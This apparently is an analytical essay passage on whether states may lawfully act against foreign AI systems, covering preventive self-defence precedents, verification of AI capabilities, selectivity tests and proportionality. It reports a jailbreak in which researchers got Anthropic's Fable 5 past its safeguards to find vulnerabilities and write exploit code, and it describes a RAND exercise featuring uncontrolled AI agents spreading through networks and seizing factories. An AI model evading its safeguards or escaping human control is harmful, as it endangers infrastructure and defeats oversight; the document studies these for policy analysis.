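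Luban accepts a narrower exception for serious threats from rogue states, and Shue (2005) reads the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. That exception gives State A little justification, since building a powerful model does not make State B a rogue state. The worry about frequency, however, applies especially strongly to AI. By AI Frontiers' count, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models in 2025. Under a general licence, each new model could give some government a reason to attack.

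Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, looked for a middle course in *Striking First* (2008). He warned that a globally accepted Bush Doctrine could lead to war between India and Pakistan or between China and Taiwan, according to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*. The same reasoning could have justified attacks on the Soviet Union and China shortly before they acquired nuclear weapons. But Doyle also thought that the existing law sometimes leaves a state too little time to protect itself. He therefore proposed four standards for the rare cases in which a state may act early and alone:

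- **Lethality** is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat.
- **Likelihood** is the probability that the threat will materialise.
- **Legitimacy** covers the traditional criteria of proportionality and necessity, and whether the state has deliberated properly.
- **Legality** concerns whether the threat arises from unlawful conduct, and how far the proposed response is itself lawful.

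State A's case could be strong on lethality if the system could cut off electricity to hospitals. It would be weak on legality, because State B has broken no rule by letting the company train a model. Likelihood is the hardest to judge. Doyle estimates it using theories of how states behave, which are little help in predicting how an autonomous AI system will behave or what a private company will do with one. A reviewer for the Cato Institute also complained that the four standards ignore procedure and institutions. For example, State A could apply all four in secret and decide in its own favour.

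### From Osirak to Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who once helped draft self-defence claims for the US government, recalls the American reasoning that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another was not enough to justify force. State B's lawyers could make almost the same argument.

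Israel kept its policy of denying nuclear weapons to its regional adversaries, and in 2007 it bombed a reactor in Syria. The United States was more careful about its formal claims. President George W. Bush's administration spoke openly of prevention before invading Iraq in 2003, but its legal case was that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

Israel next attacked Iran's nuclear sites, on 13 June 2025. The day before, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Schmitt thought that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the attack under his own test:

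- **Intent.** Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. Some observers dismissed this as talk for a domestic audience, but Schmitt would place the risk of a misunderstanding on the side that makes the threats.
- **Capability.** Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, and American intelligence had assessed in March that it was not building one. Schmitt would stretch this condition to cover a weapon that the adversary is likely to acquire soon and could then hide underground.
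- **Last opportunity.** American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June, two days after the attack, so diplomacy may not have run its course.

Schmitt concluded that Israel did not have a case under the traditional reading of imminence. Others disagreed both with him and with each other. In the Lieber Institute's series, *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the strikes as a response to an imminent attack, while *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that they were not lawful self-defence.

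The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) claims collective self-defence of Israel and describes Israel's strikes as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Norway's prime minister saw no legal basis for the attacks, although Macron shared their goal, according to Law Times' *France, Norway say US, Israel military strikes on Iran lack legal basis*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, praised Israel for doing "the dirty work".

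On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, again during negotiations. Mediators had just completed a third round of indirect talks and were preparing another in Vienna, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Iran told the Security Council that the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) again cited collective self-defence and a continuing conflict, and asserted that Washington had exhausted peaceful measures.

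The State Department went further in its April statement, saying explicitly that the United States was not relying on imminence. It argued that the conflict had never ended, and that a state already in a conflict does not have to show again before each operation that force is necessary. Just Security's critic replied that this confuses the law on how states fight, which applies whenever they are fighting, with the law on whether they may resort to force at all. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that does not make Russia's attack lawful. The US defence secretary had also announced a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war" in June 2025. The State Department answers that the pause was not stable or permanent enough to end the conflict in law.

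Many of Washington's allies avoided the legal question. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported American action to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke of a dilemma, according to Richter's *The Israeli/US Attack on Iran and the Federal Chancellor's Dilemma* (2026). But Spain accused the United States and Israel of breaking international law, as Birchard (2026) reported in *Iran war*, and so did Switzerland, according to Reuters' *Iran attacks breach international law, Swiss Defence Minister says* (2026). Israel had called the strikes preventive, but Norway's foreign minister objected on legal grounds that a preventive attack requires an imminent threat, L'Orient Today reported.

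None of this amounts to a new right of preventive self-defence. Customary law forms partly through states claiming a legal right, and in both years the United States formally justified its actions on other grounds. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) says the UN Charter has never allowed preventive self-defence. The political consequences of breaking the rule do seem to have become milder since 1981, when even the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted to condemn Israel's attack. A powerful state that attacks an unpopular one can now expect several of its allies not to comment on whether the attack was legal.

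### What carries over to AI

State A's lawyers could argue that it must act before it loses the chance to do so effectively. Copying a model's weights to servers in other countries protects an AI system much as a deep bunker protects a warhead, and it takes far less time than building a bunker. If Schmitt is right that a state may act against weapons an adversary will soon acquire and hide, the same reasoning might apply to a nearly finished model.

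Most of the rest of the American argument does not apply to State A. The American claim of a continuing conflict depended on years of earlier attacks, including Iranian missile barrages against Israel in 2024. State A and State B have never fought, so State A cannot make the same claim. State B has not threatened to destroy State A either.

Iran had also accepted treaty limits on its nuclear programme, and the IAEA could check whether it complied. No comparable treaty limits what State B's company may train. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* finds that international law regulates peacetime preparation for war only weakly, even when a government openly develops weapons. State A would therefore struggle to present the training run as a violation that reveals bad intentions.

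Uranium enriched well beyond what a civilian power station needs is some evidence of a military purpose, and the American letter of June 2025 relied on this evidence. An AI model's abilities are much more ambiguous. A system that can find a flaw in a power company's software could help an attacker exploit the flaw or help the company fix it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observe that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

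Another difference is that a nuclear weapon generally does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so it makes sense to ask what the adversary intends. An AI system might cause a disaster because its developers lost control of it. Nobody would then have "committed" to an attack in Schmitt's sense, and State A would face a serious danger with no adversary whose intentions it could prove.

### What outsiders can observe

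Governments disagreed about Iran even though inspectors had been measuring its uranium for years. The IAEA's board passed a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, reporting that the agency could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, saw no immediate threat from the same programme. The disagreement was largely about Iran's intentions. State A would also have to argue about intent, but with much less information about the technology.

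Outsiders can track chips, construction and power use, but AI Frontiers warns that these are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers had spent on comparable systems. It partly credited advances in algorithm design. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised, although their intelligence agencies had been following Chinese AI for years.

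A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. In the opposite error, American agencies miss a powerful new design because it needs no unusual hardware. Laboratories that spread their work over many sites are harder to monitor, and a government that fears sabotage may release false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

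High stakes make the problem worse. Suppose State A puts the probability that State B is about to gain a decisive system at *p*, its own loss if that happens at *L*, and its loss from a successful attack of its own, including from retaliation, at *C*. If State A only compares expected losses, it attacks whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. A government that regards the threat as existential therefore needs hardly any evidence, and State B can make the same calculation. AI Frontiers describes the resulting spiral, in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack first. A rule that accepted weaker evidence for larger threats would encourage this spiral.

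*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and chips could use cryptography to confirm how their owners had used them without revealing the details of the training. This monitoring would give each side some warning, but a record of computation shows how large a training run was, not what the finished model can do or how anyone plans to use it.

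Closer inspection also reveals more of what the other side has good reason to hide. An inspector who learns enough to judge an AI model may also learn enough to copy the methods behind it. Daley compares the problem to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and the final treaty did not ban underground tests. Daley adds that a country with a large lead in AI might refuse monitoring altogether if it expects the lead to last.

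Spying raises the same difficulty. An agent inside State B's company could report to State A on how capable the model is, but could also steal it. If State B caught the agent, it could not know whether State A had wanted the agent to assess the model or steal it.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Evidence can remain inconclusive even after an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American research organisation RAND tested this with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each two-hour session had two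 turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

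During the first turn, participants' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible because Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

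Participants also suggested measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action. Once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, participants in all four sessions wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel to China set up before any such crisis.

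The exercise is modest evidence of how governments would behave. Every participant played an American official, two-thirds were analysts, and they had only two hours to decide whether to go to war. RAND also designed the first turn to leave the culprit unknown. Even so, the exercise shows a mistake that State A could easily make. It might blame a rival for a runaway AI system and attack the country whose help it most needs. State A would be acting before any attack, so it would have even less evidence than the players did.

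### What State A would have to prove

State A would need separate evidence on several points to justify bombing the data centre, and outside observation would help with only some of them.

| What State A must show | What it can see from outside | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The system can run major cyber operations unaided | Chips, power use and construction | Test results for this model, or a copy to test |
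| Someone has decided to use it against State A | Public threats, if there are any | Orders to attack, or comparable proof of a decision |
| State B is responsible | Contracts, ownership and official statements | Proof that officials direct the operation |
| This is the last chance to act | New data centres in other countries | Plans to move the weights, and reasons why later defences would fail |
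| Peaceful means cannot work | State B's public replies to warnings | A record of serious offers that State B refused or ignored |

Suppose in the second month State A has satellite images of a new power line and customs records of chip deliveries. These show that the site is growing, but it also serves banks and hospitals, which may simply need more computing. On this evidence, State A could lawfully stop its own companies from selling chips to the developer. If it was wrong, it could lift the restriction.

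In the fourth month, an informant inside the company supplies test results showing that the model broke into a simulated power grid without human help. State A now has good evidence of capability, and a strong reason to warn State B and protect its own grid. It still has no evidence of intent, because a company that sells security software would run the same test.

In the fifth month, State A learns that State B's armed forces have given the system a list of targets in State A's grid. This is much more serious, and it ties the system to State B's government. But armed forces often prepare for wars they do not expect to fight, so a target list alone does not prove that State B is irrevocably committed to attacking. An order to attack on a particular date would come close to proving it. State A would then have to explain why it could not defeat the attack by disconnecting the targets or repairing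 the flaws the system would exploit.

Oakley argues that a state that uses force on grounds of necessity owes the public a thorough account of its evidence. State A's best evidence comes from an informant, and publishing the test results could put the informant's life in danger. The state might share them privately with a few other governments, but the rest of the world would have to take its word. At the Security Council in February 2026, Russia's delegate dismissed the American case against Iran by recalling what the United States had said about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

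The informant might instead report that the company's engineers are losing control of the model. State A would then have evidence of a grave danger to both states, but not of a planned attack. Showing the evidence to State B's government would make more sense than bombing the data centre, because State B's officials can switch off its power.

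## How states choose which cases justify intervention

Even with perfect evidence, a state could not act against every AI system that might do harm, because there are too many. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious security problems for the United States. The US government cannot intervene against all of them when it struggles even to test their models. By the time of the paper, the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late.

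A government will choose which cases to act on whether or not it has a rule. Without one, its choice may depend on which system made the news, which competitor complained, or which country it already dislikes. Selectivity criteria are meant to constrain that choice. If the government publishes them, other countries can also learn what is likely to make it intervene.

### Four tests from foreign policy

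Governments have had the same problem with wars. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, gave the best-known answer in a speech of November 1984, a year after a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission with vague aims. Weinberger said that the United States should send troops into combat abroad only if:

- the engagement is vital to its own interests or those of its allies;
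- it commits itself wholeheartedly, with the intention of winning;
- it has clearly defined political and military objectives;
- it keeps reassessing whether its forces match those objectives;
- it has reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress;
- force is the last resort.

George Shultz, the secretary of state, publicly disagreed. He thought no president could be guaranteed public support in advance, and that such strict conditions would rule out limited uses of force, for instance against terrorists.

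President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 in May 1994, seven months after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. The directive covers United Nations peace operations, and its conditions become stricter as American involvement grows. Before voting for an operation, officials consider whether it advances American interests and whether there is a threat to international peace. The directive recognizes three kinds of threat: international aggression, a humanitarian disaster with violence, and the sudden overthrow of a democracy or gross human-rights abuses with violence or the threat of it. Officials also consider whether the operation has clear objectives, adequate means and a realistic end point, and whether the consequences of doing nothing would be unacceptable.

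Sending American personnel requires meeting further conditions. The risks to them must be acceptable, their participation must be necessary for success, and Congress must be willing to support it. If combat is likely, there must also be enough troops and a plan to win decisively. Officials weigh all these factors together, so failing one does not automatically rule out American participation.

In a speech in Chicago in April 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, British prime minister Tony Blair proposed five questions for deciding when to intervene militarily. He accepted that a country that tried to right every wrong would do little else, but he wanted a test that some cases would pass. His questions were whether the states considering intervention were sure of their case, had exhausted diplomacy, could sensibly undertake military operations,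 were prepared for the long term, and had national interests involved. He said that these were not absolute tests. He interpreted national interests broadly, arguing that oppression threatens international peace when it drives masses of refugees into neighbouring countries.

In *World Order* (2014), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked what the United States should seek to prevent however it happens, and alone if necessary, because it threatens the survival of the society. He then asked what the country should seek to achieve even without allied support, what it should achieve or prevent only with an alliance, and what it should stay out of even if its allies urge it to act. His last question was which values it wants to advance. These questions sort threats by how much allied support a state needs before it acts, but they do not provide a way to recognise a threat to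 survival.

### Three AI systems put to the tests

All of these criteria except Kissinger's were written for decisions about using soldiers. A government does not need to exhaust diplomacy before it stops selling chips, and stopping is usually lawful. The results below are for sabotage or a military strike, and milder measures are discussed afterwards.

| Test | A system used only for repression at home | A system that enables attacks across borders | A rival's lead in general AI |
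|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberger | No, because no vital interest is at stake | Yes, if vital services are in danger and other means have failed | Doubtful, because the objective is unclear and alternatives remain |
| Directive 25 | Possible only if the abuses are gross and violent | Yes, if it amounts to international aggression | No, because a lead is not a threat to peace as the directive defines one |
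| Blair | Rarely, because a strike would not end the repression | Yes, if the evidence is sound and a strike would work | No, because nobody can be sure of the case |
| Kissinger | With allies, or not at all | Alone if survival is at stake, otherwise with allies | Depends on whether a lead threatens survival |

If State B's police use AI to read private messages and identify dissidents, the harm may be enormous, but it falls on State B's own people. Destroying the servers would leave the police, the prisons and the informers in place, so an attack would struggle to meet Blair's test that military operations be sensible. Milder measures, such as export controls, fit better. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its export blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. In Kissinger's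 terms, this is a measure to take with allies, since a company that cannot buy American components may buy Japanese or European ones.

Remler would rank domestic repression higher. He argues that a Chinese system threatens American security if it can suppress dissent at scale or lock developing countries into Chinese infrastructure, because a stronger Chinese Communist Party is more dangerous abroad. But if every capability that strengthens a rival government counts as a threat, the national-interest test excludes almost nothing. Remler's recommendations are much more modest than this definition. They are mainly faster testing, security alerts and meetings with allies, which would not stop China from using any AI system.

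A system that enables attacks across borders, which is State A's worry, does best on all four tests but still does not pass them easily. Directive 25 refers to aggression, which fits a state that orders an attack better than a company whose customers include criminals. Weinberger's demand for clear objectives is also difficult to meet if copies of the weights exist elsewhere, because destroying a particular data centre would be a clear objective but would not achieve State A's purpose.

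The tests give the most conflicting results when applied to a rival's lead in general AI. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest would place such a lead in Kissinger's first category, as something their country should act alone to prevent. Those who expect the country that is behind to catch up, or to be protected by its nuclear weapons, would not. The tests cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what the technology will do. But applying Weinberger's test does show a practical problem with sabotaging a rival to keep a lead. The government has no obvious point at which to stop, because the rival will start again.

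Remler also argues against judging systems by their rank, because officials who look only at rankings become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He prefers to ask what a system can do in absolute terms, such as whether it can conduct a cyber campaign unaided. This is a better rule for selecting cases, because a system that can disable hospitals is just as dangerous to them if it ranks fifth in the world, and a company can come first on a mathematics benchmark without its system posing a threat.

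### How trade law tests a claim of national interest

All four tests leave the state to judge its own interests. Trade law is a rare area in which outside judges have reviewed that kind of decision. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally prohibits export bans, so State A could breach it by barring its companies from shipping chips to State B. Article XXI exempts any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause exempts actions taken to fulfil duties under the UN Charter.

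For decades governments disputed whether the words "it considers" made each state the only judge of its own claim. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on the question in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed.

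The panel rejected it and examined the claim in steps. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political or economic differences alone were not enough. It let Russia define its own essential security interests in good faith, but said that a state must explain those interests in more detail the further the situation is from war. Finally, it asked whether the measures could plausibly protect those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been an emergency since 2014.

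In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but rejected its security defence for failing to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts, because it found no plausible connection between that failure and the emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to accept those rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear cases, so the findings have had no legal effect.

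The same reasoning would sort the three AI cases differently than the foreign-policy tests do. If State A withheld chips because of repression inside State B, it would have trouble arguing that it was protecting its own security, and would do better to rely on a separate exception for public morals. A chip ban after cross-border attacks had begun would almost certainly pass. A ban meant only to keep State B's economy behind would fail, but State A's lawyers would instead argue that the chips supply State B's armed forces or that relations have reached a crisis. Either claim could be true of serious rivals.

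This test applies only to trade obligations, so it could not excuse bombing a data centre. It also covers only some AI trade, because access to a model over the internet is a service, not a good. The WTO's services treaty has a similar security exception, but it mainly protects companies that want to sell abroad, so a foreign customer who loses access to a model has little basis for a claim under it.

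Some treaties set a stricter test. The 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, rather than measures a state "considers" necessary. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice therefore judged for itself whether the 1985 American trade embargo was necessary. It found the embargo unnecessary, partly because the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years and gave no evidence that they had just become a threat. The embargo broke the treaty, though not the general rule against intervention. Before relying on a security clause, a state should therefore check the exact wording of any treaty it has with the other state.

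### Planning to stop China's general AI

American policy debate already covers the third column of the table. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington research organisation CNAS, assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists. AGI means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, is a former national security official in the Obama administration. One of his nine recommendations is that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and how, it might try to keep China from building AGI.

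Stokes's study recommends holding an exercise and includes bombing as an option to examine, but press coverage turned it into a call for air raids. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as Stokes's advice, though the passages it quotes describe what a state that has fallen behind could do, starting with sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Missiles and bombs are "the final option", which Stokes describes as the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also quotes the observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centres.

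Stokes was more specific at an online event a week later, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This goes beyond a tabletop exercise, because agencies that know what evidence they need will start collecting it, but it is still not a proposal to attack. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, acknowledges that Stokes himself warned of military escalation.

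The study's analysis also weakens the case for intervening. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance, since a government would first have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence at an acceptable cost. It also finds that China's AI developers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, although AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. It does not assume that anyone could observe the moment AGI arrives. If all this is right, the United States could risk a war to prevent something that China is not mainly trying to build and that might not give China a decisive advantage.

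An exercise could still be useful if it made officials say which harm they want to prevent. The study identifies five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: faster economic growth, control of the information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval. Weinberger would have considered only some of these threats to vital interests. Faster growth would make China a stronger competitor, but if that justified an attack, governments would always have grounds for war. New weapons might qualify. Loss of control might too, but it would also endanger China's leaders, so it would be sensible to contact them first.

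An exercise also has drawbacks abroad, because Chinese planners who learn that the Pentagon is rehearsing strikes on their data centres have no way to tell whether it is only training or preparing a real attack.

### The restrictions on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government chose one AI system for intervention, although its developer was American. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cut off foreign users in a letter to the company.

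Accounts of what followed conflict, sometimes because reporters described different stages. The government's letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic chose to comply by disabling both models worldwide, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the government ordered the worldwide shutdown, but the letter did not require it.

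Reports also differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg News found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on another copy, says he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both reports can be accurate, since the letter named the kind of risk the export rules require but apparently offered no evidence of it. That also fits Anthropic's same-day complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

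A report by Amazon researchers seems to have prompted the government's decision. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of the report, in which the researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reported, and credited the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts can be true, because an outside report can prompt an official evaluation.

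Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to co-operate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source at the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that officials had already said the controls were coming when Amodei spoke with them. Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions a request to withdraw the model. The company disputed that the jailbreak was serious, and later built a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

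The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models and announced it on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). S&P Global's statement that the agency "partially reversed" the restriction is true only of the first step.

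None of this explains why the government chose Fable. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily repeat the experiment. If the result is correct, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with a competitor's model the same day.

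The government's argument was stronger than the Amazon demonstration suggests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model with safeguards. Officials who learned of one way around them could reasonably worry about more serious ones, even if the first led to nothing new. That worry would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but it does not obviously justify cutting off every Canadian and Japanese user.

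Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's reach as unprecedented, because the rule on military intelligence users is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm also notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

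Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the worrying capability was unique to this model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. The answers matter because the administration and Anthropic had already clashed. According to Reuters, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the restrictions on the model. Nothing public proves him wrong, but without published criteria the government has little evidence to offer people who doubt him.

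Anthropic has since proposed its own criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if other models can do the same. Governments should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it would be used to judge. But such a scale measures danger, and would give a jailbreak the same score whoever made the model.

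### Is selectivity a double standard?

TechRadar and Global Times both criticise the CNAS study. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if the United States may bomb Chinese ones because it fears Chinese AGI. Global Times adds that once any country can label a supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat, no country's infrastructure is safe. The argument does not depend on who makes it, although Global Times has its own reasons for doing so and Beijing would probably not apply the principle rigorously to itself.

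The weak point of the national-interest test is that its meaning depends on which government applies it. Two states can each sincerely find the other's AI system intolerable, so a norm that permits intervention whenever the intervener's vital interests are at stake would permit each to attack the other. For general AI, this is especially awkward for the United States. American companies have the most capable models, so a rule that allowed states to stop a dangerous leader would give China the better claim today.

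An absolute capability test, such as Remler's, would avoid part of this problem because it gives the same result for every user. It would also put American systems near the top of the list. Remler answers that the greatest risks come from the political system behind a model. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and no Chinese company can safely refuse the party. The difference is real, although the Fable order showed that Washington can also force a developer to act within hours. An American company can at least take its government to court, as Anthropic was already doing with the Pentagon. But a test that counts the owner's political system against a model will convince few governments outside the intervener's own alliance.

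Defenders of selectivity reply that a demand for consistency can become an excuse for doing nothing, and that states should help the people they can even if they can't help everyone. In spring 1994, as the Clinton administration was completing Directive 25, Rwandan extremists were murdering hundreds of thousands of Tutsi. Washington used the new criteria to resist sending a larger UN force. Few people would say that this failure obliged NATO to abandon the Kosovo Albanians five years later for the sake of consistency. The political theorist Chris Brown defended inconsistency on similar grounds in a 2003 essay, arguing that governments have to judge each case on its circumstances and will always have mixed motives.

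The defence of selective intervention works well for rescue but less well for AI, because intervening against one developer helps its competitors. A state that shuts down a dangerous foreign laboratory while ignoring an equally dangerous one at home removes a risk, but it also reduces competition for its own industry. Selective rescue rarely benefits the rescuer in this way, so outsiders have more reason to suspect the motive in AI cases.

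The other reason is that partial action may achieve nothing. Refugees whom NATO protected in Kosovo were safer even though people elsewhere went unprotected. But if State A disables one AI system and attackers can switch to another with the same ability, nobody is safer. Disabling only some systems is better than doing nothing only if the disabled system can do something its substitutes cannot, or if stopping it gains enough time to repair the attackers' targets. Export officials could have tested in an afternoon whether Fable's competitors had the same ability by giving them the same prompts.

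Limited resources can excuse State A for acting against one dangerous system and not another, but not for using a standard that it would reject if State B used it. Before sabotaging the company's training run, State A's ministers could describe the system without naming its owner and ask whether they would accept the same sabotage against one of their own country's laboratories. If State A has a serious cybersecurity industry, it probably has a laboratory that fits the description.

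## How much harm an intervention may cause

A state may have sound evidence and a good reason to target a particular AI system, and still do too much damage in stopping it. Proportionality limits that damage. It involves several comparisons, and an act that passes one can fail another.

### What lawyers compare the harm with

A state acting in self-defence may do what is necessary to end the attack. Its response does not have to match the attack in kind or cost. If an AI system in State B is shutting down State A's power stations one after another, State A may destroy equipment worth far more than the lost electricity, provided nothing less harmful would stop the shutdowns. State A may not then destroy State B's other data centres to hold back State B's economy.

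Judges also consider scale. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf without killing anyone, and the US Navy responded by attacking Iranian oil platforms and warships. The International Court of Justice held in 2003 that the response was out of proportion to the mining of a single ship.

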